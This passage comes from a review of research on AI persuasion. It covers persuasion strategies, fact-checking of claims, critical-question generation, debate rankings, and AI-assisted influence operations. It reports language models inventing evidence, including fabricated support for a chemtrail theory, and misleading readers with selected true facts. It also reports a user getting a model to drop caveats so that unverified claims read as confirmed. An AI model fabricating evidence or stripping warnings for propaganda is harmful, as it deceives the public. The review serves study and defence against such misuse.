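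Each model received one of eight instructions at random. The basic one told it only to be as persuasive as it could, and the others each described a strategy. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each strategy's effect and that of the basic instruction. Its last two columns cover only the third study, which used only leading commercial models of the time. A claim here means a statement that could be fact-checked.

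| Strategy | What the model had to do | All studies | Third study | Claims per conversation, third study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and much evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Mega | Choose freely among the other strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine techniques from debates in the British parliament | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
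| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Share experiences and tell a story | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the listener's own moral values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before arguing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

The information strategy moved opinion by 10.6 points compared with the control group, and the basic instruction by 8.3. Even deep canvassing, the worst strategy, must have moved it by nearly 7, so most of the effect did not depend on which strategy the model used. The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of strategy. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points, although they were thought to be the same size.

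The order of the strategies also varied somewhat. In the first set of conversations, which used many smaller models, debate scored slightly higher than information. The strongest models gained the most from the information strategy, presumably because they had more facts to draw on. The format may put deep canvassing at a disadvantage, because several turns of listening leave little time for argument.

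None of these strategies is an argumentation scheme. The information prompt calls for facts but does not specify how they should support the conclusion. A model could follow it by quoting experts, predicting consequences or reasoning from cause to effect, and would probably do all three in one conversation. The experiments therefore test the content of arguments more than their structure.

Norms is the closest to an argumentation scheme, because showing that other people agree is roughly an argument from popular opinion. Overall, it did no better than the basic instruction. This is weak evidence against relying on the scheme in politics, though it may work better for habits such as recycling, where people care what their neighbours do.

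### Is it the information that persuades?

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the number of factual claims is a key reason why some models and strategies persuade better than others. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more attitude change. They estimate that the number of claims explains 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions they tested. They also suggest that AI could surpass even elite human persuaders because it can produce so much information so quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes a direct test against champion debaters.

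The evidence that factual claims make conversations more persuasive is good but not conclusive. The researchers randomised the strategies, not the number of claims, and a conversation full of facts may also persuade because it seems better prepared or more serious. The correlation between claims and persuasion across strategies was 0.77, but with only eight strategies, the plausible range runs from 0.09 to 0.99. The norms strategy is an exception to the pattern. In the third study, its conversations contained nearly three times as many claims as those with the basic instruction, yet they were slightly less persuasive. Presumably the content of the facts matters too, since learning that many people support a policy is less useful for judging it than learning what it would do.

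### The cost in accuracy

The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A language model with web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 percent as accurate (above 50 out of 100). On a sample of 198 messages, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

| Model | Accurate claims, information strategy | Accurate claims, other strategies |
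|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 72% | 82% |

The researchers found that the most persuasive combination of model, strategy, training and personal data had an average effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. Conversations using this combination contained about four times the usual number of claims, and 30 percent of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent normally.

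The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a model to use made-up information, its accuracy fell by another 2.5 points, but it became no more persuasive. Across the experiments, conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The false claims probably appear because a model told to produce 20 facts runs out of good ones. If so, a campaign could keep most of the extra persuasion by checking the facts and deleting the false ones, although the experiments did not test this.

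Schemes carry a similar risk. A model asked for an argument from expert opinion may invent the expert and the statement if it has no real ones to cite.

### A judge trained on changed minds

These experiments also check model judges in a way that ratings cannot. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far people's beliefs would change. In each new conversation, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

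For two open models, selecting replies this way added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3. For commercial models, the gain was only 0.63 points, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much. Participants were randomly assigned to conversations with or without this selection, so the gain is good evidence that a model can identify more persuasive replies. But the model that chose the replies was trained on measured attitude change, so the result is not a reason to trust scores from a model that has only a prompt and a scoring scale. Selection also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points in the open models.

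### Personal data and single messages

The experiments support the previous section's conclusion about tailoring. Some models received the person's initial view and their explanation of it, and others were also trained to use details such as age and party. Averaged over these methods, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. This benefit is probably real, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, but it is about a fifth of what the information strategy added.

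ArguMessage and most other scheme-based systems write single messages. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, while a conversation with the same model moved it by 8.8. A month later, the two effects were almost the same, at 3.0 and 3.2 points. These later figures are less precise, but they suggest that the disadvantage of single messages may shrink over time.

### Separating what an argument contains

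If information matters, the next step is to find out which information. Saenger, Hinck and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this in *AutoPersuade* and tried it on arguments for veganism. They took 93 arguments, mostly from advocacy websites, and had GPT-4 write shorter versions of each, some meant to be more persuasive and some less. Another 100 arguments that GPT-4 wrote from scratch brought the total to 1,309.

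People recruited online saw two arguments at a time and chose the more persuasive one, making 5,180 choices in all. The researchers turned these choices into a score for each argument with the Bradley-Terry model, which also ranks players from the results of their matches. If argument A has strength a and argument B has strength b, then:

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

A second model then looked for topics in the arguments. It starts from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. An ordinary topic model would look only for topics that describe the texts well. This one also looks for topics that predict which arguments people chose, by minimising a combined error:

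L = α × (error in describing the texts) + (1 − α) × (error in predicting the scores)

The value of α determines whether the topics mostly describe the texts (near 1) or predict the scores (near 0). Saenger and colleagues set α to 0.5 and used ten topics. They derived the topics from two thirds of the arguments and used the remaining third to estimate how an argument's score changes when a topic becomes more prominent. Using separate arguments guards against topics that only seemed to matter by chance. They also controlled for length, because longer arguments tended to do slightly better.

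The method was better at explaining arguments' persuasiveness than at improving it. When the researchers changed the topics in a range of ordinary arguments, people's choices supported the estimates. When they used the same estimates to try to improve the best arguments, the new versions were not reliably better. An average effect may not apply to an argument that is already strong. Each original argument had also appeared in only about eight comparisons, so some may have ranked at the top by chance.

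Asking GPT-4 for more persuasive arguments also made little difference. The "more persuasive" versions scored 1.03 on average and the "less persuasive" ones 0.96. By the formula above, an argument scoring 1.03 would beat one scoring 0.96 only about 52 percent of the time.

Saenger and colleagues were interested in the content of arguments, not in rhetorical strategies, so they did not compare schemes, but their design would suit such a comparison well. Researchers could label each argument with its scheme and estimate the effects of scheme and topic together. They could then compare an argument from expert opinion about animal suffering with an argument from consequences on the same subject, and each scheme would have dozens of messages instead of one. They would have to measure attitude change instead of using paired choices, since choosing the more persuasive argument is another form of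 rating. Saenger and colleagues accept that such judgements may not match changes in behaviour, and say that their method can use behavioural measures instead.

### How much of the effect belongs to the scheme?

There is no reliable estimate of how much a scheme adds to a message's effect. The only direct comparison measured perceived persuasiveness, and it could not separate the effect of the schemes from that of the wording of its ten messages. The large experiments measured attitude change, but they tested strategies that do not correspond to schemes.

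The structure of an argument probably makes some difference, but usually less than its content. In the political experiments, the best strategy moved opinion by about 10 points, less than 4 points more than the worst, and that strategy was an instruction to add facts. In the comparison of schemes, the same pattern of argument did badly when it referred to a football star and fairly well when it referred to a trained colleague.

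A scheme may still help indirectly, by making the writer supply things that persuade. Someone who follows the scheme for expert opinion has to name an expert, and someone who follows practical reasoning properly has to connect the advice to a goal the reader has. Without a scheme, a writer might leave these out. If this is how schemes work, they could help a hurried writer a good deal but would add little for a well-informed writer who would include these things anyway.

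A health campaign about salt should therefore find a real cardiologist and good evidence before choosing between the expert opinion and commitment schemes. If it can afford a test, it should compare several messages for each scheme and measure readers' attitudes to salt, not their opinions of the messages.

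## How are the facts and the reasoning checked?

A message can fit its scheme and still be false or misleading, so it needs three further checks: whether its premises are true, whether its reasoning holds up under the scheme's critical questions, and whether the writer has left out anything that would change the reader's mind.

### The football star's diet

In one ArguMessage text, a college football star recommends a high-protein diet for energy. The message fits the "argument from position to know" scheme, but it still needs all three checks.

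Checking the facts means finding out whether the star really recommends the diet and whether such a diet gives people more energy. An interview might confirm the recommendation, but the effect on energy needs to be checked against nutrition research.

The reasoning is weak even if the star is sincere. Walton's scheme for argument from position to know has three critical questions: whether the source is in a position to know, whether the source is honest, and whether the source really made the statement. An athlete knows how they feel on a diet, but that does not put them in a position to know what it will do for other people. The advice may still be right, and citing a dietitian who agrees with it would repair the argument.

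Omissions are harder to spot because the text may contain no trace of them. A company that sells protein powder might be paying the star, or the reader might have kidney disease, for which doctors often advise limiting protein. The question about honesty could reveal the payment, but none of the three questions would prompt a checker to consider kidney disease. However, ArguMessage's version of the scheme ends in advice, so the message also relies on practical reasoning, a scheme that includes a question about side effects. A checker therefore needs the questions for both schemes.

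*Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024) distinguishes critical questions that challenge an argument's conclusion from those that challenge the link between its premises and conclusion. In the footballer's argument for the diet, asking whether trials have found any effect on energy challenges the conclusion, while asking what a footballer knows about nutrition challenges the link and leaves open whether the diet works.

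### Checking claims one by one

The traditional way to check facts is to ask an expert, as ArguMessage's designers planned to do. This is slow, so researchers who study language models increasingly use other models as fact-checkers. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, used a system with four steps:

1. A language model splits each text into separate factual claims, leaving out opinions and advice.
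2. It discards claims that are too vague to check.
3. It labels each remaining claim as supporting or opposing the position under discussion.
4. A different model, which can search the web, scores each claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true). The researchers counted scores below 40 as false.

Costello and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that the web-searching model's verdicts are close to those of professional fact-checkers. Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 for a similar method, which is high enough to compare average accuracy across thousands of conversations. It is less helpful to a health service deciding whether to approve one leaflet, because a correlation does not measure how many false claims the checker misses.

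Scheme-based messages also contain claims that a checker could easily overlook. In the message about Dr Marsh, the most obvious claim is that eating less salt lowers blood pressure. A system that checked only this claim would approve the message even if Dr Marsh did not exist. The system also needs to check who she is, what her field is and what she said. ArgU's fact-faithfulness score measures whether an argument uses the facts that the system received, not whether those facts are true.

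Another approach is retrieval, in which software first finds evidence and then gives it to the model that writes the message. GenIE similarly used a store of medical facts. Retrieval makes a model less likely to invent a source, but the model can still misreport the source or choose only the evidence that supports its argument.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues used their fact-checker in four experiments with 3,996 Americans to test whether language models are more persuasive when they argue for true claims. The models did not follow argumentation schemes, so the experiments provide evidence about AI persuasion in general.

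Each person described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 took part. A model then argued for or against the theory, at random, in a conversation where the participant could send up to ten messages. Afterwards, the participant rated their belief again. The fact-checker classified 91 percent of the theories as false and 2 percent as true, so arguing against the theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

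The table shows the average change in belief, in points. In every study except the third, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence.

| Study and model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. GPT-4o with almost no safeguards (1,092 people) | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| 2. Standard GPT-4o (814 people) | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
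| 3. Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate (818 people) | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| 4. Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| 4. Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| 4. Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

The fourth study had 1,272 participants, divided among these three models and GPT-5.2.

In the first two studies, the models were about equally good at raising and lowering belief. In the fourth, Claude changed people's beliefs more when it argued for the theory, and Gemini did so more when it argued against it. Arguing for the truth was therefore not consistently more persuasive. Making more false claims did not obviously help either, since Gemini made the largest share of them but raised belief less than Claude or Grok.

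One participant in the second study thought the government might be spreading "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour, and rated this belief at 49. GPT-4o agreed and supplied fabricated evidence, and the rating then rose to 99. After a second conversation, in which another copy of GPT-4o corrected the false claims, the rating fell to 10.

Most participants changed their minds much less than this, but the corrections worked on average. In the first study, average belief was 5.8 points lower after the corrections than at the start. The researchers also told participants that the AI had probably misled them, which would rarely happen outside an experiment. Participants gave their final ratings straight away, so it is unclear how long the effect lasted.

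Arguing for the truth did produce very large changes more often. In the first study, 16 percent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it.

Arguments against the theory also had a larger effect on what people were willing to post. In the fourth study, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theory reduced the share who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for the theory raised that share by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and neither increase was quite significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately find plausible.

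Readers' impressions were a poor check on accuracy. In the first two studies, people rated the model's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted the conspiracy theory. A combined analysis of all four studies suggests the opposite, so this preference may not be general, but a high rating for strength still doesn't confirm that a message is true.

### Telling the model to be accurate

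In the third study, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When the model argued for a conspiracy theory, the share of its claims that were false fell from 22.8 to 5.9 percent, and the model's effect on belief fell by more than 60 percent. Its arguments against a conspiracy theory remained about as effective.

GPT-4o did not try to promote the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to. Often it began by listing accurate facts and ended by arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average in these conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it had about 64 percent of its earlier effect. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that about half of the overall drop in its effect came from the conversations where it did not try, and about half from weaker arguments in the rest.

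The accuracy instruction may not explain the whole effect, because the researchers also removed the permission to invent evidence. The study therefore cannot show what an accuracy instruction would do if the rest of the prompt still encouraged lying. The participants were recruited separately from those in the second study and were about 11 years younger on average, but this probably matters little, since arguments against the theories worked about equally well in both groups.

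GPT-5.2 behaved much like this without being told to be accurate. It argued for the theory in only 21.4 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to, and argued against it more often. Only 3.6 percent of its claims in these conversations were false, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points.

Even accurate claims could mislead. Costello and colleagues found that in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the models that argued for the theories still raised belief, by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the first two studies and by 5.1 in the third. The researchers call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. For example, a model could truthfully say that the American government once hid unethical medical experiments from the public. This makes chemtrails sound more plausible, but it is hardly evidence that they exist.

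A fact-checker that scores claims one at a time will approve a text like this. Catching it requires checking how the claims support the conclusion and what else the reader would need to know.

### Generating critical questions

Software can now write critical questions about an existing argument. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 13 teams built systems to do this. Each system wrote three questions about each of 34 short texts, most of them from political debates and online discussions. A question counted as useful if its answer could challenge one of the arguments in the text.

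The competition used texts and questions from a larger collection. For *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025), journalists and fact-checkers who specialised in misinformation labelled nearly 5,000 questions as useful, unhelpful or invalid. After three rounds of improving the guidelines, agreement between the experts was only moderate (kappa = 0.54). Expert review is therefore an imperfect standard for this task, and a system could not be expected to satisfy every expert.

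The winning system produced 69 useful questions out of 102 (67.6 percent), and the runner-up produced 64. The organisers also tried two models with a simple prompt, and the better one produced 54.

Automatic scoring would have produced a different winner. It gave each new question the label of the most similar question that experts had already labelled, so a good question that resembled none of these got no credit. The eventual winner had many unmatched questions, and only 51 of its questions were counted as useful. When people read the unmatched ones, they judged 18 more to be useful.

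Favero, Frases and colleagues (2025) describe the winning system in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*. GPT-4o wrote eight questions about each text, four with the text's argumentation schemes in the prompt and four without. It then chose the best three. The team had developed this approach with two smaller models, Llama 3.1 to write the questions and Gemma 2 to choose among them.

| Information about schemes in the prompt | Useful questions chosen |
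|---|---|
| None | 57.7% |
| All the text's schemes together | 56.5% |
| Each scheme in a separate prompt | 51.6% |
| One set of questions with schemes and one without | 62.4% |

Schemes helped only when the system also wrote questions without them. The size of that benefit is uncertain, because the same combination scored 57.2 percent when Favero and colleagues tried it three times on a larger set of texts. Three of the top four teams used schemes, but one team found that they made its questions rigid and formulaic. Another, which built its questions directly from the schemes, did poorly on practical reasoning and expert opinion, two of the schemes that a health campaign would be most likely to use.

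The systems were much better at writing useful questions than at recognising them. In another test, Favero and colleagues had Llama 3.1 write eight questions for each text. Choosing perfectly among them would have given 93.5 percent useful questions, and choosing at random gave 55.9 percent. Gemma 2's choices were useful only 59.3 percent of the time. Calvo Figueras and Agerri found the same weakness in other models. When they asked models to label questions directly, agreement with people never exceeded a kappa of 0.1.

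Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the 11 models that Calvo Figueras and Agerri tested, and 56.65 percent of its questions were useful. These models are now well out of date, and a current one would very probably do better. Some of the mistakes are still worth looking for. In one text, Hillary Clinton discussed a trade agreement without naming it, and many systems made up the missing details. In another, a debate moderator challenged Donald Trump, and many systems wrote questions for Trump when they should have questioned the moderator's argument.

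Some questions were also too general. About half of the questions from the two Qwen models followed one of two patterns, such as asking what evidence a speaker provides for a claim. That question is reasonable for the football star's message, but asking it would not reveal that the star may know little about nutrition.

### Answering the questions

Critical questions test an argument only if someone answers them and someone judges the answers. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) automated most of this process. They gave nine language models 200 moral dilemmas and asked each model for a verdict and a justification. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the argumentation scheme in the justification and adapted the scheme's critical questions to the case. The model under test then had to answer them.

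Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether the answers were reasonable to believe, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion. They agreed 89.6 percent of the time on whether a defence had failed on at least one point, and people settled the other cases. About 18 percent of defences failed. Two judges who marked failures at random at that rate would agree about 70 percent of the time, so kappa is roughly 0.65. This is good agreement, but both models could still have made the same mistakes.

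Failure rates ranged from 1.0 percent for GPT-5.4 to 54.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Very few failures came from irrelevant or unreasonable claims. Most came from answers that gave too little support, which tended to contain more cautious words and expressions of doubt. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring cannot distinguish justified qualifications from evasive ones.

This would be a serious problem in checking persuasive messages. Suppose a model is questioned about its defence of the high-protein diet, and its reply includes the concession that the diet may be unsuitable for people with kidney disease. The concession makes the advice safer but could lower the model's score. A confident denial of any risk might score higher, especially if the judges did not look up the facts. The experiment used moral dilemmas without agreed answers, so it did not test how well the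 judges would catch a confident factual error.

A simpler measure counts how many critical questions an argument answers. *TRACE* includes this in its score for scheme fit:

coverage = critical questions answered / critical questions that apply

If the football star is honest and really does recommend the diet, the message satisfies two of the three critical questions for the position-to-know scheme, so its coverage is 0.67. But it fails the most important question, which is whether the star is in a position to know. *TRACE* uses critical questions only for screening and leaves the final judgement to more formal tests. That seems sensible, because one bad answer can defeat an argument even if all the other answers are good.

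### Persuading readers and winning under formal rules

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the debaters whom readers find most persuasive also win under formal rules of argument. Its program, PERSUASIO, treats each sentence in a debate as one of six moves: making a claim, asking why, giving a reason, asking for an opinion, conceding a point or withdrawing one. The program records what each side has committed itself to. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own, and a debate that goes on too long is a draw.

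Thirteen computer science undergraduates took part, along with GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Each model had three configurations: the plain model, several agents that divided the work, and the same agents with retrieval. These 22 debaters produced 192 debates. Separately, 3,234 people made 9,702 judgements by reading pairs of short excerpts and choosing the more persuasive debater. The researchers turned both sets of results into rankings with the Bradley-Terry model.

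| Debater | Rank with readers | Rank under formal rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, agents and retrieval | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, agents and retrieval | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, plain | 3 | 4 |
| Grok 3, agents | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, agents | 5 | 11 |
| Mistral Medium, agents and retrieval | 6 | 5 |
| Mistral Medium, agents | 7 | 8 |
| Mistral Medium, plain | 8 | 2 |
| Grok 3, plain | 9 | 12 |
| Average of the nine model configurations | 5.0 | 8.0 |
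| Average of the 13 students | 16.0 | 13.9 |

Readers ranked all nine model configurations above every student. Under the formal rules, a student came first, five students were in the top ten, and the two configurations that readers liked best came 13th and 14th. The models still ranked higher than the students on average, but the differences between the two rankings show that readers' preferences are an unreliable guide to who wins under the rules. About 38 percent of all pairs of debaters were in opposite orders in the two rankings, compared with the 50 percent expected if the rankings were unrelated.

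Adding retrieval to the agents improved the readers' ranking of all three models. The formal ranking improved for Mistral Medium but fell slightly for GPT-4o and sharply for Grok 3. The system retrieved political arguments from 2020 and 2021, partly to give the model a consistent political character. It did not look up verified facts, and Robinson and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of what the debaters said. The experiment therefore suggests that retrieved material can make a text more appealing, but it did not test whether retrieving good evidence makes a text more accurate.

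The formal ranking also depends on more than logic. A model lost if it conceded, even to a good point, and each model decided for itself whether it had conceded. A stubborn model could therefore avoid losing by never admitting defeat. The rules also include no test of whether a claim is true. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge the problem with self-judgement and suggest comparing the results with an independent judge's.

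Every debate was about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Using one topic made the comparison fair, and it cannot explain why the two rankings differ, but it limits how far the result applies to other subjects. Political disagreements like these depend partly on values, so a debater can often maintain a position without contradicting any evidence. In a debate about salt and blood pressure, good evidence might force an opponent to withdraw a claim, and the formal ranking might then be closer to a measure of who was right.

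The students were not practised debaters, and some did not know the difference between left-wing and right-wing positions, so persuading readers better than they did is not a demanding test. Weak opposition is probably not the only reason the models did better with readers, though, since *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that AI also did better than expert debaters. The students' good results under the formal rules are more surprising given their inexperience, and skilled debaters might have done even better.

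Each student took part in fewer than five debates on average, too few to be confident about individual students, and the researchers did not calculate margins of error for the rankings. The models debated far more often, and nearly nine tenths of their appearances were against other models. Better human debaters would therefore have had little effect on the order of the models, including the low formal rankings of the two configurations that readers found most persuasive.

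## What changes when messages are produced in bulk?

The checks in the previous section take time for every message, but a language model can write another message in almost no time. When a campaign produces thousands of messages, checking them will therefore be much harder than writing them.

### The cost of writing and the cost of checking

Suppose a health campaign uses ArguMessage's 14 schemes with 20 goals, 10 actions and 30 audiences. The number of combinations is:

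14 × 20 × 10 × 30 = 84,000

A program that fills every combination will also produce messages that make no sense, such as one recommending walking to work to improve skin texture, and somebody has to find them.

Checking 84,000 messages at one minute each takes 1,400 hours, or 35 weeks of full-time work. A minute is long enough to read a short message but not to confirm that the expert it cites exists. At ten minutes each, the job would take one person about seven years.

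Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. If each message and its prompt use 500 tokens, the whole set uses 42 million tokens. The prices below are round figures that roughly cover the range from small models to very capable ones.

| Price per million tokens | Cost of 84,000 messages |
|---|---|
| $1 | $42 |
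| $10 | $420 |
| $50 | $2,100 |

If reviewers earn $20 an hour, even the one-minute check costs $28,000, which is 13 times the highest figure in the table and more than 600 times the lowest.

Writing used to be the main expense in a mass messaging campaign. Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people producing propaganda around the 2016 US election. At its height, it published almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. At that rate, 84,000 messages would take about 19 months.

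The amount of checking depends on how the messages are written. With templates, a reviewer can approve the 14 templates and the 200 pairs of goals and actions separately, which might take a few hours, although some combinations will still produce faulty messages. A language model can add a new claim to any of the 84,000 messages, so a reviewer who approves one can't assume the next is sound.

Software can do some of the checking, but small error rates matter more at this scale. If 5 percent of the messages contain a false claim, that is 4,200 messages, and a checker that catches nine out of ten of them will still miss 420.

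### Why volume could be dangerous

One reason to worry about bulk persuasion is that a language model can easily reword the same claim many times. Campaigns have long posted identical text from many accounts, a tactic known as copypasta. It exploits the illusory truth effect, the tendency to find a statement more believable after seeing it repeatedly. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* raises the possibility that AI will make such repetition more effective, because readers and platforms would have no identical text to notice.

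Variety also makes targeting practical. The evidence so far is that tailored messages do little better than one good message, but an operator can also use targeting to tell different groups incompatible things. Each group is unlikely to see what the others were told.

A third concern is that one operator can look like many independent people. An argument from popular opinion is stronger when people have reached the same view separately, so ten strangers who agree are better evidence than one person using ten names. Checking messages one at a time will not reveal the deception. "My electricity bill has gone up" may be accurate about prices and mislead the reader only about who is saying it and how many others agree.

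Finally, the checks are voluntary, so their cost limits honest users more than dishonest ones. A health service has good reasons to spend $28,000 on reviewers or to send fewer messages. A careless campaign can skip the checks, and a hostile one may want to keep the false claims.

All of this is plausible, but it concerns only the writing of messages. An operator also has to get people to see them, and a language model does not provide an audience.

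### A propaganda site before and after AI

The website DC Weekly belonged to a Russian influence operation and posed as an American news outlet. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the site's articles from before and after 20 September 2023, when its operators began using AI.

Until then, the operators had copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the partisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. Afterwards, they used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. They also had AI score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to use. The researchers analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, or about 94 a day.

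After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. The researchers chose the busier part because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the increase. They could not rule out that the operation changed in other ways at the same time.

AI probably increased DC Weekly's output by giving the operators more articles to choose from. Mainstream stories had the wrong slant for the site, and a model could change it. The increase would otherwise be a little surprising, because copying an article is even easier than having a model rewrite it.

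Wack and colleagues also conclude that the site covered a wider range of topics. Their main measure was entropy, calculated for each article and then averaged:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45, but it measures how many topics each article mixes, not how varied the site is. A site with one article on each of 28 topics would score zero, because each article would cover only one. The wider range of sources is better evidence that the coverage broadened. A separate analysis found that articles dealt with guns and crime much more after the switch, even after allowing for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

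The quality of the propaganda does not seem to have declined. In a survey of 880 Americans, articles about Ukraine from the two periods were about equally persuasive, and readers found the site equally credible. The survey used only ten articles from each period.

Most of DC Weekly's articles probably served to make the site look like a real newspaper, which lent credibility to more than a dozen invented stories. One was that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media.

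The operators evidently did not read everything they published. Some articles still contained the model's notes on its instructions, including a note that the text favoured Republicans and Trump.

### What AI companies have found

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on people they have banned for misusing their models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described ten cases, including comment spamming that apparently came from the Philippines. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) described a commercial influence service that used Claude both to write and to decide when the service's fake accounts should comment on, like or share other people's posts.

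Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations, and OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two from China. Both companies use the Breakout Scale, which measures how far content spreads but not whether it changes anyone's mind. The scale runs from Category One, for content that stays in one community on one platform, to Category Six.

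| Operation | What it produced | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency, reported by Anthropic | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, on some 70 fake news sites | Category Two, with little engagement |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia, reported by Anthropic | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | Category Two |
| Fake news in Bangladesh, reported by Anthropic | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Category Three, with no evidence of a wider audience |
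| Political posts in Kenya, reported by Anthropic | Posts in batches of 50 | Category One |
| Chinese comments on data centres and tariffs, reported by OpenAI | Large batches of short comments, some from invented Americans | Category One, with little or no engagement |
| Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic, reported by Anthropic | Daily scripts and posts | Category Four |

High volume did not bring a large audience in these cases. The French agency's network had more than 250 accounts to comment on its articles, but most of its content got little response from real people. The radio operation reached much further because it already had a station, and local news outlets carried its material. Anthropic found that state media gave the nine operations it examined their widest genuine reach.

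OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian media network, who generated seven tweets with one prompt. Investigators found six of them on different accounts. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and was on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and was on an account with 827 followers. Six tweets are a small sample, and their wording differed, but wording is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

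OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes an operation that supports the same conclusion. Russian operatives had set up a false research centre in Latin America. OpenAI placed the operation in Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But the operatives used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) explains that much of the centre's published work was original research by local employees who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

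OpenAI also banned an Iranian group that had placed almost 100 articles under false names. The company investigated both groups' campaigns and found that stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

These cases are not a fair sample of AI propaganda, because each company sees only the operations that use its own models and that it catches. Some had little reach because the company stopped them early. OpenAI also describes a Chinese operation, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, that ran models on its own computers, where no outside company could monitor their use. Still, the reports are good evidence that producing thousands of items is not enough to attract readers.

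They also support some of the concerns. The French agency rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. In a Russian state media operation, Claude flagged some claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed.

Some of the most intensive targeting involved few people. Members of an Iranian opposition network had Claude imitate a real activist, using about 8,400 of his posts to match his style, and hold live conversations with his contacts. They also compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. This took far more effort per person than a mass campaign would, and Anthropic does not report whether it persuaded anyone.

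### Invented experts

Several of these campaigns supplied the expert source that an argument from expert opinion needs. One Russian operation placed articles in African news outlets under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found his byline on 53 articles but no credible evidence that he existed.

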